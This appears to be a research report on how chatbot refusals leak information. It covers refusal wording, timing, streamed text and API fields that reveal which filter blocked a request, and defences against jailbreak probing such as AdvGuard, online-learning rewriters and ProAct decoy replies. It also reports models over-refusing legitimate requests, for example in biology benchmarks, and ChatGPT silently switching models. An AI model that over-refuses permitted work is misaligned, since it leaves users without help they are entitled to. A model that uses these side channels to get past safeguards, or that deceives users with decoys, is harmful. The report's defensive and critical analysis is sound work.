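- "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music."
- "Sorry, the model generated an answer that mentioned heavy metal music."

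Both messages have fixed wording, but they reveal which rule the user broke and which filter caught it. An operator can prevent this by pasting the same neutral sentence into both boxes.

### The pattern of refusals

Changing the wording of refusals cannot hide which requests a service refuses. Yang and colleagues needed only this pattern to tell four open-source filters apart, so uniform wording would probably not have stopped them. They tested only filters that are trained models, not lists of banned words or moderation services run by other companies, both of which a bank might well use.

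### How long a refusal takes

Delay can show where in the service a refusal came from, because an output filter has to wait for the model to write something. If the model writes N tokens before the filter checks them, the delay is roughly

delay = N × g + D

where g is the time per token and D is the time the check takes.

*SentGuard* (2026), which describes a filter that checks replies sentence by sentence, reports 36 milliseconds per check and an average reply of 160 tokens in 16 pieces. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports 9.8 milliseconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 99.2 for the 70-billion one. Putting these figures together, and assuming that an input check also takes 36 milliseconds, gives these delays:

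| What the filter blocks | Delay with the 8B model | Delay with the 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 0.04 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| The first sentence of the reply | 0.13 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| The whole reply, once finished | 1.6 seconds | 15.9 seconds |

A customer who waits 16 seconds for "Sorry, I can't help with this request" can guess that the model wrote an answer and a filter blocked it. If the service checks each sentence before the model continues, the delay also shows roughly how far the model got. With the smaller model, a refusal after 0.67 seconds would suggest that the filter stopped the answer at the fifth sentence.

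The type of filter affects the delay too. The filter in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), which reasons about each request before deciding, took 0.664 seconds per request on one graphics chip, compared with 0.067 for a version that didn't reason. The difference is about 300 times the two milliseconds that Canvel and colleagues exploited on a local network.

These are laboratory figures, and delays on a real service vary with traffic and the length of the reply. No published attack seems to have timed the safety filters of a live chat service. The closest evidence comes from attacks that time other parts of a service:

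- *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) examined caches, which save work by reusing the results of earlier requests. Its tests indicated that Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI shared caches between users, so a fast reply could reveal that someone else had sent a similar request.
- *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) describes an eavesdropper who learns about a conversation from the timing of encrypted traffic. The attack still worked after several services had fixed a separate leak through message length.

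Ordinary internet delays therefore don't reliably hide timing differences inside a service. Someone could probably tell an early block from a late one by repeating a request, at least when the difference is a second or more. Telling two fast filters apart would be much harder.

### Making every refusal equally slow

An operator could hide the timing difference by delaying fast replies. *Mirage* (2026) uses this idea against cache attacks. The service still reuses earlier results, but holds each reply long enough that it looks as though it was computed from scratch. This saves computing power but doesn't get replies to the user any faster.

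The same approach would work for refusals, but it would make some of them slower. In the example above, a bank using the larger model would have to delay an input filter's refusal by almost 16 seconds to match the timing of a refusal sent after the model has written a full reply. The bank could shorten that delay by stopping the model at the first bad sentence, but it would then need to hide which sentence that was.

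A fixed refusal always has the same length, so the user learns nothing from small variations. But an eavesdropper who can't read the encrypted messages might still recognise a refusal because it is much shorter than a normal answer. Asking the model to write to a set length doesn't reliably prevent this. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes an attack that infers a model's decision from how long the model takes to explain it. When the researchers asked for 60-word explanations, the attack's success rate fell to 61.9% for GPT-4o but rose slightly, to 80.3%, for Gemma 2 9B. Using software to pad every message to the same size would be more dependable.

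### Text that disappears

When a service streams its replies, users may see the beginning of a reply before the fixed refusal appears. The point where the reply stops suggests what triggered the filter.

Bedrock lets operators check the text before the user sees it or in the background while the reply appears. Background checking is faster for honest users but can leave part of a blocked answer on the screen. Redpanda, whose software connects AI agents to models, notes that once a reply has begun, the system can't report a block as an ordinary error message. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, but the bank's customer may already have taken a screenshot.

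When OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it sometimes holds back the whole reply until an extra check passes. If the check fails, the user sees none of the reply. This prevents the partial leak but creates a delay that the user may notice. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a check can slow down the reply, and that a notice about one doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules. An attacker would still learn that the request was close enough to a sensitive subject to trigger a check.

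### What commercial services return

Even when every refusal has the same wording, the largest leaks may come from the data sent with it. The major providers give developers very different amounts of detail.

OpenAI reveals relatively little when it refuses a prompt. In *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted an error with a fixed message and the code "invalid_prompt", which revealed only that the prompt may have broken the usage policy. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a more specific code, "cyber_policy", which names the subject. Developers can also request separate moderation scores, according to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*.

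Google's system for individual developers, described in its *Safety settings*, returns an error for a block, with a short reason such as "safety" or "jailbreak". The Google Cloud version can return much more. An example in Google's *Safety and content filters* shows a blocked reply with a probability score of 0.95 and a severity score of 0.43 for dangerous content, plus scores for three other categories. Someone who saw these scores could measure whether a small change of wording had helped. But the adjustable filters are off by default for recent Gemini models, so many refusals will be ordinary text from the model.

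Microsoft uses four severity levels instead of fine-grained scores. Its *Guardrail annotations (classic)* says that developers can receive these levels even for filters they have set not to block anything, so they can see the level a filter assigned to a request that got through.

| Service | How a block appears | Category | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude API | Successful response marked as a refusal, with a short explanation | Usually | No |
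| OpenAI, API | Error code, sometimes with a fixed message | For some subjects | Separate moderation scores on request |
| Google, Gemini API | Error 400 with a message | Broad reason | No |
| Google, Google Cloud | Reason code; blocked text removed | Detailed for replies, limited for prompts | Probability and severity for replies |
| Microsoft, Azure | Error 400 for a prompt, "content_filter" for a reply | Yes | Four severity levels |
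| AWS, Bedrock | Operator's fixed message, marked "guardrail_intervened" | In an optional log | None in AWS's example |

Bedrock's optional log is called a trace. In the heavy metal example, it includes the forbidden topic and the time the filter took, 240 of the 721 milliseconds, so anyone who can read it doesn't need to time the replies. When Bedrock masks personal details, the trace also contains the original names and email addresses. AWS warns developers to treat it as sensitive.

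The format of a refusal can point to a provider, whatever its wording. Anthropic's classifiers return a successful response, while Google's Gemini API returns error 400. Software between the bank and the model can add its own signature. For example, agentgateway, which passes requests on to models, returns error 403 by default when a Bedrock filter blocks something.

A fixed refusal sentence can achieve little if other fields in the response reveal details about the model and its filter. In an example from *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, by the business software company Infor, the refusal text is only "Blocked due to policy violation." The fields beside it give the category (violence) and the exact version of Claude, and show that the filter blocked the user's message rather than the reply.

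If the bank's website passes the provider's response to the browser unchanged, a customer can read every field with the browser's built-in tools, even if the page displays only the bank's stock refusal. The bank's server should therefore send the browser only the stock refusal. The bank also has to catch refusals that bypass its filter settings. AWS shows Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock returning the model's name and Anthropic's category and explanation instead of the operator's message.

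## Can a service detect or mislead someone who is probing it?

A service can often detect someone who sends dozens of similar requests, but it will probably miss a fingerprinting attempt of six or eight messages. It can also mislead automated attacks with decoys, harmless replies that look like successful jailbreaks. In one set of tests, decoys cut the average success rate of the PAIR attack from 34% to 1%. But those tests didn't include attackers who expected decoys or measure what happens when an honest user gets one.

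### Limits and warning signs

A patient attacker can stay just below any fixed limit on messages. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) therefore recommends watching for accounts that repeatedly approach their limit without reaching it. It also recommends looking for sessions whose messages differ by only a few characters.

A service can also react to repeated refusals. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) describes a tutoring service that slows down or pauses a student's session after several blocked messages in a row. This feature blocked no attacks in the paper's tests because they used single messages with no history or timing.

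### Grouping similar requests

AdvGuard, the detector of system prompt extraction in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, works in four steps:

1. A classifier scores each message by itself and blocks it if the risk score is above 0.8 out of 1.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining message to the most similar earlier message in the session, if the two are similar enough. Linked messages form a group.
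3. Once a group has 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its links are unusually strong and numerous.
4. If they are, a small neural network examines the pattern of links to distinguish an attack from honest repetition, such as repeated edits to a letter. If it finds an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

In tests that mixed four attacks with harmless messages, AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. When the harmless messages came from real conversations, the classifier alone caught 69% of attack messages, and grouping raised this to 100%. The whole process added about 33 milliseconds per message.

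The false alarms would matter more on a real service. One message in ten was an attack in the mixed tests, but a bank would see a much smaller share. Suppose 100 of its 100,000 messages are probes. AdvGuard would catch all 100, but at the false alarm rates from the conversation tests (1.3% to 3.4%), it would also block about 1,300 to 3,400 honest messages. Only 3% to 7% of the blocked messages would be probes.

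AdvGuard is also poorly suited to detecting fingerprinting, which it wasn't built to do. LLMmap needs eight messages, which differ from one another by design. AdaptPrint needs six, all reasonable questions about the service's topic. Neither tool would send nearly enough messages to form a group of 30.

Attackers can also divide their requests among several accounts, a case that AdvGuard's design excludes. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses this by comparing each request with earlier ones from all users, and a second model then judges related requests together. It detected more of these attacks than a standard monitor and added little delay for most users, though the slowest 1% of requests took noticeably longer. The operator must store and compare all users' conversations, and a bank's customers might object to that.

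*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that grouping similar requests stops existing iterative attacks but not attacks adapted to this defence. The grouping also raised the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%.

### A defence that learns during the attack

Most safety filters stay the same while an attacker looks for a way past them. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) presents one that changes after refusals. A small language model rewords each user's message before it reaches the main model. Attackers often hide a jailbreak's purpose in long or confusing text, so a clearer version should be easier to refuse. Clearer wording may also improve answers to harmless questions.

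The rewriter first learns to recover the plain harmful request from a jailbreak version of it. It then practises on both harmful and harmless requests, using reinforcement learning, which rewards it according to how the main model replies. For a harmless request, the reward is

R = S(y, a) − max( 0, [S(y, r) − S(a, r)] / [1 − S(a, r)] )

Here y is the main model's reply, a is a good answer, r is a refusal, and S measures how similar two texts are, from 0 to 1. The first term rewards a reply that resembles the good answer. The second lowers the score if the reply is more similar to the refusal than the good answer is. For a harmful request, a and r swap places.

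The third stage takes place while people are using the service:

1. A program checks the main model's reply for any of 208 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help with that request".
2. If it finds one, it treats the user's message as harmful and uses it to train the rewriter, so that slightly reworded versions will also lead to refusals. The rewriter updates every five steps.
3. The rewriter also practises on a sample of its old training examples, so that it doesn't forget how to handle other requests.

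Because an attacker sends many near-identical messages, these updates could push the rewriter too far in one direction. The team prevents this by splitting each update g into a part that repeats the direction of recent updates (g∥) and a part that is new (g⊥). The rewriter applies

g′ = 0.01 g∥ + g⊥

so it keeps everything new and only 1% of the repetition. This turned out to be the most important component. Without it, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded about 11 percentage points more often.

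Kaneko and colleagues tested the defence against five iterative attacks, training the rewriter each time on the other four. An attack succeeded if Llama Guard, a safety filter, classed the main model's reply as harmful. These are the average success rates, with one attack omitted for GPT-4o mini because it requires access to the model's internals:

| Main model | No defence | Rewriter without live updates | Rewriter with live updates |
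|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 94% | 55% | 32% |

Live updates therefore reduced the attacks' success rate by 15 to 23 percentage points beyond what rewriting achieved alone. This is good evidence that a service can benefit from learning during an attack, though about three in ten attacks still succeeded. The attacks could adapt to the defended model's replies, but nobody had redesigned them to exploit the updates. About a third of the test requests were harmful, so the rewriter had far more attacks to learn from than it would at a bank.

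The main risk to honest users comes from treating every refused message as harmful. If the bank's chatbot wrongly refuses a tax question because it mentions a fund, the rewriter learns to make the chatbot refuse similar questions too. Rephrasing the question, which might otherwise have got the customer an answer, could then become less likely to work.

The paper's test of harmless use wouldn't reveal this problem. It measured how poorly a model predicts reference answers to ordinary questions and tasks (perplexity), and didn't count false refusals. Perplexity fell from 6.8 to 5.9 for GPT-4o mini and from 7.2 to 6.3 for OLMo 2, with no significant change for Llama 3. Perplexity was slightly lower still without live updates.

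### How ProAct writes a decoy

ProAct, the defence by Zhao and colleagues, applies the honeypot idea to individual replies. It has three steps:

1. **Spot a refusal.** A language model checks whether the main model declined the request. If it didn't, the user gets the original reply. If it did, ProAct passes on a short description of the topic.
2. **Write a decoy.** A second model writes a harmless reply that looks like compliance. It might present a meaningless string of symbols as coded instructions, for example. This model sees only the topic, which makes it less likely to write something harmful by accident.
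3. **Revise it.** A separate judge decides whether the decoy looks like a harmful answer to the request. If not, the judge explains why and the second model tries again. ProAct sends the decoy once the judge is fooled, or sends the latest version when it runs out of attempts.

An automated attack usually has its own judge, which tells it when to stop. ProAct tries to make the attack stop too early, with a useless reply that it counts as a success. Formally, the aim is to choose the service's replies T(p) to the attacker's prompts p so as to maximise

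E[ S_attacker(T(p)) × (1 − S_true(T(p))) ]

Each score S is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one. S_attacker is the attacker's judge's verdict, and S_true is the correct verdict. The product is 1 only if the attacker's judge labels a safe reply harmful. It is 0 for an ordinary refusal, which the judge labels safe, and for a real jailbreak, which is actually harmful.

The average covers only attack prompts. Nothing in the formula counts against a decoy that goes to an honest user.

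### ProAct's results

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct with four attack methods, six models and four benchmarks of harmful requests, a total of 96 combinations. PAIR, TAP and DAGR each look for a single message that works, while X-Teaming builds up to its goal over a conversation. These are the average success rates for each method across all models and benchmarks:

| Attack method | Without ProAct | With ProAct |
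|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 1% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% |

With ProAct, the attack success rate was below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations, compared with 18 without it. But the strongest attacks often still worked. On AIR-Bench, X-Teaming's success rate fell only from 97% to 78% against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 95% to 80% against the 32-billion-parameter one. On JailbreakBench, it fell from 79% to 69% against Llama 3. ProAct acts only after a refusal, so its decoys can't help when the model fails to refuse.

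Adding an output filter to ProAct helped a lot against X-Teaming. On GPT-4.1 mini, 8% to 26% of these attacks succeeded against the filter alone, depending on the benchmark, and 0% to 2% succeeded against the filter with ProAct. DAGR attacks still succeeded 30% to 41% of the time against the combination, about as often as against ProAct alone.

The tests may overstate how easily decoys fool attackers. GPT-4.1 mini was the judge for both ProAct and the attackers, so ProAct tested its decoys on the same model they had to deceive. A GPT-5 judge gave 100 decoys an average of 4.5 out of 5 for compliance, compared with 4.8 from GPT-4.1 mini. The effect therefore isn't limited to one judge, though neither model is among the strongest of late 2026. The paper's success rates also come from the attack tools' own reports, and the paper doesn't explain how decoys were kept from counting as successful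 attacks.

### Does ProAct leave honest users unaffected?

The paper states that ProAct doesn't reduce the model's usefulness. Its evidence is IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model follows instructions about things like word count and formatting. GPT-4.1 mini and the larger Qwen2.5 model got exactly the same scores with and without ProAct.

Different results were very unlikely because models seldom refuse to write a paragraph of a given length, so ProAct rarely had a refusal to act on. The paper reports that ProAct generated an average of only 3.4 extra tokens per request on a sample of IFEval tasks, compared with 814 on harmful requests, which supports this explanation. The benchmark shows that ProAct rarely interferes with requests the model would answer anyway, but it doesn't measure how much worse ProAct makes things for someone whose harmless request the model wrongly refuses.

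That harm could be considerable. The service tested with the Jev filter refused 27 of 250 harmless requests. With ProAct, the people making those requests could have received decoys instead. After an ordinary refusal, they would at least know to rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

A "harmless" decoy can also be false, because "harmless" here means only that it doesn't help anyone commit a harmful act. One developer's customer was searching for a tube to detect gas in a workplace, and the service returned an error. If it had invented details about the tube instead, someone might have bought the wrong safety equipment.

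The bank would have a similar problem. ProAct is meant to respond to safety refusals, but its instructions for spotting a refusal don't distinguish these from refusals based on an operator's business rules. A customer who asked about moving savings into shares could get convincing but fake investment advice from a chatbot that the bank had told not to give any.

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stalls suspected attackers with vague replies and then pretends to cooperate. On four older models, it held average attack success to between 6% and 14%, lower than any other defence tested. But the evaluation also left out borderline requests that the system might mistake for attacks, because its harmless conversations covered ordinary tasks such as writing and mathematics.

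### Attackers who expect decoys

None of ProAct's tests included an attacker who knew about decoys. Such an attacker could check whether a reply contained anything usable before accepting it as a success. A person would soon discover that a supposedly coded message meant nothing. Once attackers can recognise a decoy, they know that the request failed and that they should try again, just as they would after a refusal.

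Li and colleagues tested what they call adaptive attacks, but these compressed a whole attack into one message and weren't designed to recognise a decoy.

Evidence from decoy servers, or honeypots, suggests that attackers could spot decoys much more often if warned about them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an AI agent recognised open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included clues about them, and 19% of the time when they didn't. Decoy replies may be harder to recognise, since they can differ each time. Still, if they work mainly because attackers don't expect them, they will probably become less effective as more services use them.

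Timing could also reveal a decoy. ProAct has to finish writing and checking its reply before the user sees any of it. At 9.8 milliseconds per token, a plausible speed for a small model, generating 814 extra tokens one after another would take about eight seconds. A long pause followed by an unusually cooperative answer would be suspicious.

A decoy might confuse a fingerprinting tool, much as a reply taken from another model does, but nobody has tested this. The effect would probably be small, because LLMmap sends only one harmful request.

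### Is it acceptable to deceive users?

On a plain reading, decoys conflict with the major developers' rules on honesty. OpenAI's Model Spec says that, by default, models should not mislead users. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to. ProAct is meant to make someone believe they have received something they haven't. The paper's impact statement discusses protection against misuse but doesn't mention deceiving users.

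A language model writes ProAct's decoy and the user sees it as the chatbot's own answer, so it would be a weak defence for an operator to say that these rules govern the main model and that ProAct is separate software.

The argument for decoys is stronger when the recipient is an attack program. Security teams already use honeypots against intruders, and few people think intruders are entitled to truthful responses from a server. Wasting an attacker's time also seems less serious than helping with a weapon. If ProAct could reliably identify automated attacks, its deception would be fairly easy to justify.

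ProAct reacts to a single refusal without identifying the user as an attacker, and people receive refusals for many innocent reasons. Waiting for stronger evidence would protect more of those people but give up much of ProAct's benefit, which comes from stopping attacks early. In the tests by Kaneko and colleagues, PAIR made at most 20 attempts per request, while AdvGuard's grouping needs 30 related messages, so an attack could be over before an operator got a result from AdvGuard.

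Decoys may also make people trust the service less. Once users know that a chatbot sometimes invents answers on purpose, they have reason to doubt its real answers on sensitive subjects, where accuracy often matters most. For a public chatbot like the bank's, that risk outweighs the benefit of decoys, which is untested against attackers who know about them. Decoys are easier to justify on a system that honest users have no reason to visit.

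## What do unexplained refusals cost ordinary users?

An honest user who receives an unexplained refusal gets neither the answer nor any clue about how to get it. In the most detailed user study, adding a reason made refusals a little less frustrating, and giving part of the answer reduced frustration about three times as much. The harm adds up because honest users far outnumber attackers on most services, and current models still refuse many harmless requests in sensitive fields.

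### How often models refuse harmless requests

Unexplained refusals are a particular problem in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research requests at several levels of risk. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the requests written as legitimate research, and two other models also refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused a slightly smaller share of the borderline requests (51.9%), so a biologist can't take its refusal as a sign that a request was risky.

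AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, also err on the side of caution. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested whether models would act or hold back. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have acted, and acted in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. The gap is large, but the benchmark includes about twice as many scenarios designed to provoke excessive caution (51) as recklessness (25).

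Neither figure shows how often models refuse requests in everyday use, because benchmarks concentrate on requests that are hard for models to judge. The same is true of the 27 refusals of 250 harmless requests in the Jev study. A bank's chatbot would probably refuse a far smaller share of mortgage questions.

### What a missing reason takes away

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives "I can't help with that" as an example of a bad reply to a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

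If the refusal had explained that the model doesn't teach people to steal, the shopkeeper would have seen the misunderstanding and could have asked about preventing theft. After a flat refusal, the shopkeeper doesn't know whether the problem was a word, the whole subject or a technical fault. Some people will keep rewording a request that the service will never answer. Others, like the bank customer whose tax question mentioned a fund, will give up when a small change would have been enough to get an answer.

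Unexplained refusals also make it harder for the operator to find mistakes. A customer who knows that the word "fund" caused the refusal can report that specific mistake, but one who got the stock sentence can only complain that the chatbot doesn't work. The reason has to be specific to be useful, and one as vague as "This may violate our policies" helps neither the customer nor the operator.

### Do people leave after a refusal?

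Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how often a refusal ends a conversation. Simply comparing refused conversations with answered ones would be misleading, since people who make risky requests may behave differently anyway. But models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. This gives existing chat logs something close to a built-in experiment. Kireyev estimated

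τ = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1 ]

T is 1 if the model's first reply was a refusal. Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal, and Y(0) is 1 if the user would send one after an answer. τ is the average effect of refusing on whether the user sends another message, in the conversations where the model refused.

The logs came from two public collections and covered 15 models, mostly old ones. Kireyev got precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and log sample. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

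Continuing is a poor measure of satisfaction, however. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals appeared to make users *more* likely to continue, by 8 points, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a decrease. Kireyev attributes this to users who retried the refused request, and they count as continuing even if they later gave up. The analysis also used only requests that a moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky, so some of the users who left may have made requests that should have been refused. It also didn't separate refusals that gave a reason from those that didn't.

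An operator can apply the method to its own logs for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. It would work less well for a bank that relies on a filter, because a filter that always returns the same result for the same text leaves little to compare.

### Reasons, alternatives and partial answers

People dislike refusals. Kireyev reports that on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' replies, ethical refusals won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary replies. Researchers have examined in several studies whether better wording helps.

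An early study, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), compared four styles of refusal with about 105 participants. They found brief, unexplained refusals the most frustrating and the least useful, and generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger study with 480 people in the United States. Each participant saw eight questions, four with an innocent motive and four with a malicious one, and imagined having asked them. They then rated the chatbot's replies on 7-point scales. The table shows how each type of reply compared with a full answer:

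| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the answer | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.94 | −1.21 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.77 | −2.25 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.10 | −2.19 |
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.63 | −2.98 |

Participants mostly wanted help. Compared with a flat refusal, giving a reason lowered frustration by 0.54 points and offering an alternative lowered it by 0.58, but giving a partial answer lowered it by 1.74. Giving a reason mainly made the chatbot seem more open.

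The partial answers in this study were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything had been left out. Participants still rated them slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, presumably because they couldn't see what was missing. The study is therefore weak support for hiding a refusal inside a vague answer. Users may rely on an answer they don't know is incomplete, which is a serious drawback of these partial answers and also a problem with decoy replies.

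The averages also understate how much refusals bothered people with innocent motives. Compared with full answers to people in the same role, a flat refusal reduced satisfaction by 3.9 points for people in innocent roles and 3.0 for people in malicious ones. A refusal with a reason reduced it by 3.2 and 2.2 points, respectively. These figures come from adding up the coefficients for each group in the paper's regression. The paper concludes that people in malicious roles reacted more negatively, but the regression can't support this. It treats the participant's motive, the type of reply and whether the reply suited the motive as separate influences, although in this study the first two completely determine the third. The individual coefficients therefore have no unique values, but their sums for each group do.

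### When explanations stop helping

Giving a reason for a refusal may also lose its effect if users see it too often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions with prepared answers. Some answers were correct and some were false, and most participants also saw either two or four refusals. For some participants, the refusals included the reason that the system had found too little or conflicting information.

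With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a 5-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Refusals also didn't make participants consider the system's other answers more accurate.

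These refusals were about missing knowledge, and people may react differently to refusals based on a safety rule. Still, the result should concern operators who plan to give the same stock explanation with every refusal.

Participants in the two larger studies could not use the reason for a refusal to reword their question and try again. The ratings therefore don't measure whether an explanation helps someone get the answer, which may be its main benefit. *FORK* measured task completion after a refusal, but for AI agents rather than people.

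### OpenAI's safe completions

Models may give flat refusals partly because training encourages them. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models seldom gave partial answers. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked partial answers below every type of refusal. Developers have since looked for ways to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the reply towards explanations and safe alternatives.

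OpenAI changed the training itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that when a model is trained either to answer or to refuse, its decision can depend too heavily on how innocent the request sounds. OpenAI's o3, for example, fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks but flatly refused a blunter request for the same information.

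Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. It then practises with reinforcement learning, earning the reward

r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the reply is and s is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer with s = 0 gets an overall score of 0, however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but gets a low overall score because h is low. Suppose a detailed answer has h = 0.9 and s = 0.5, and a general one has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The general answer gets the higher overall score, 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, compared with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the detailed one.

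Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in this part of their training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 requests on illicit subjects, some of them innocent:

| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
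| Experimental model with safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The experimental pair is good evidence that a model can become more helpful without becoming less safe. An automated grader also found that helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a 4-point scale, but this large gain is partly a result of the scoring rules. A flat refusal gets 1 point and general safety advice gets 2, so a model can gain a point by adding a warning. The gain was small for clearly innocent requests, which come from the users an operator should worry about most.

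When GPT-5 Thinking did give unsafe answers about biology, 14.7% of them posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, safe completion became the company's official refusal style in September 2025. But the later GPT-5.5 still refused most of the legitimate biology requests in *RefusalBench*, so the new style hasn't solved the problem of false refusals in biology.

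### Does a partial answer help attackers?

A partial answer could reveal more to an attacker than a flat refusal does. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this, so it is an inference.

An attacker who can recognise a partial answer can see three possible outcomes instead of two, so the most that the outcome alone can leak rises from one bit to log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits. The wording can leak more. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 listed the kinds of detail it wouldn't give, which shows an attacker roughly where the boundary lies. An attacker might also combine partial answers to several questions.

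On the other hand, each hint may be less useful to an attacker. With o3, a small change of wording turned a refusal into a complete answer, so it was worth trying different wordings. A model that checks its own reply should be harder to bypass by rewording, because the reply would contain the same dangerous details however politely someone asked for them.

It isn't clear which effect is larger. A good test would be to run the same adaptive attack on both models in the experimental pair, with the same number of tries, and compare the success rates and the harm in the successful replies.

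### What developers say about openness

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that a model should be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction, and then follow the rest of the request. It makes an exception for privileged information, so a bank can keep its system prompt confidential. The bank's model would satisfy both rules by saying "I can't discuss investments here."

The document also says that people should be able to see the important rules and reasons behind the models' behaviour. OpenAI applies this to its own products, such as ChatGPT, and encourages but doesn't require it for companies that build on its models. OpenAI does this mainly by publishing the Model Spec, which its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says is intended to cover every reason for a refusal. An update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

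Few customers will read a long published policy to find out why a chatbot rejected one question. Attackers are more likely to make the effort. An unexplained refusal therefore hides the general rules mainly from honest users, although it can still hide which rule applied to a particular request.

The rule against deceiving users in Anthropic's constitution allows unexplained refusals, but probably not deliberately vague answers presented as complete.

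### ChatGPT's silent model switching

A service can also change what users get without refusing. In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that some of their messages were going to a model they had not selected. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could send individual messages to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. ChatGPT would say which model was active only if the user asked.

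Many users were angry, especially those who paid to choose their model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reports that they couldn't turn the system off and that it wasn't clear when it had switched models. One user described the menu for choosing a model as "basically UI theater". The Decoder points out that OpenAI had originally presented this kind of routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", a much narrower category than conversations on any emotional topic.

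OpenAI defended the routing and kept it. In October, it updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress and began sending their conversations to that model. Users still had to ask to find out which model was answering.

Using a more careful model was reasonable on safety grounds, but there was little safety reason not to tell users. They noticed anyway and, according to The Decoder, identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Changing models in the middle of a personal conversation made matters worse. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) argues that people seeking mental health support experience a refusal as part of the whole interaction, and they may experience an unannounced change of model the same way. A short notice such as "A different model answered this message" would have told users what had changed without revealing exactly what triggered the switch.

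### How many honest users for each attacker?

Whether an operator should withhold reasons depends partly on how many honest users it refuses for each attacker. Let a be the share of users who are attackers, d the share of attackers the service refuses, and f the share of honest users it wrongly refuses. Then

honest users refused per attacker refused = f(1 − a) / (d × a)

In an example with invented numbers, 100,000 people each ask the bank's chatbot one question, and 100 of them are attackers. The service refuses 90 of the attackers. It also wrongly refuses 2% of the 99,900 honest customers, or 1,998 people. If no refusal gives a reason, about 22 honest customers go without an explanation for each attacker denied a hint.

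The ratio changes quickly with the assumptions, though the service still refuses 90% of attackers in every case here:

| False refusal rate | 1 attacker per 1,000 users | 1 per 100 | 1 per 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 22 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 111 | 11 | 1 |

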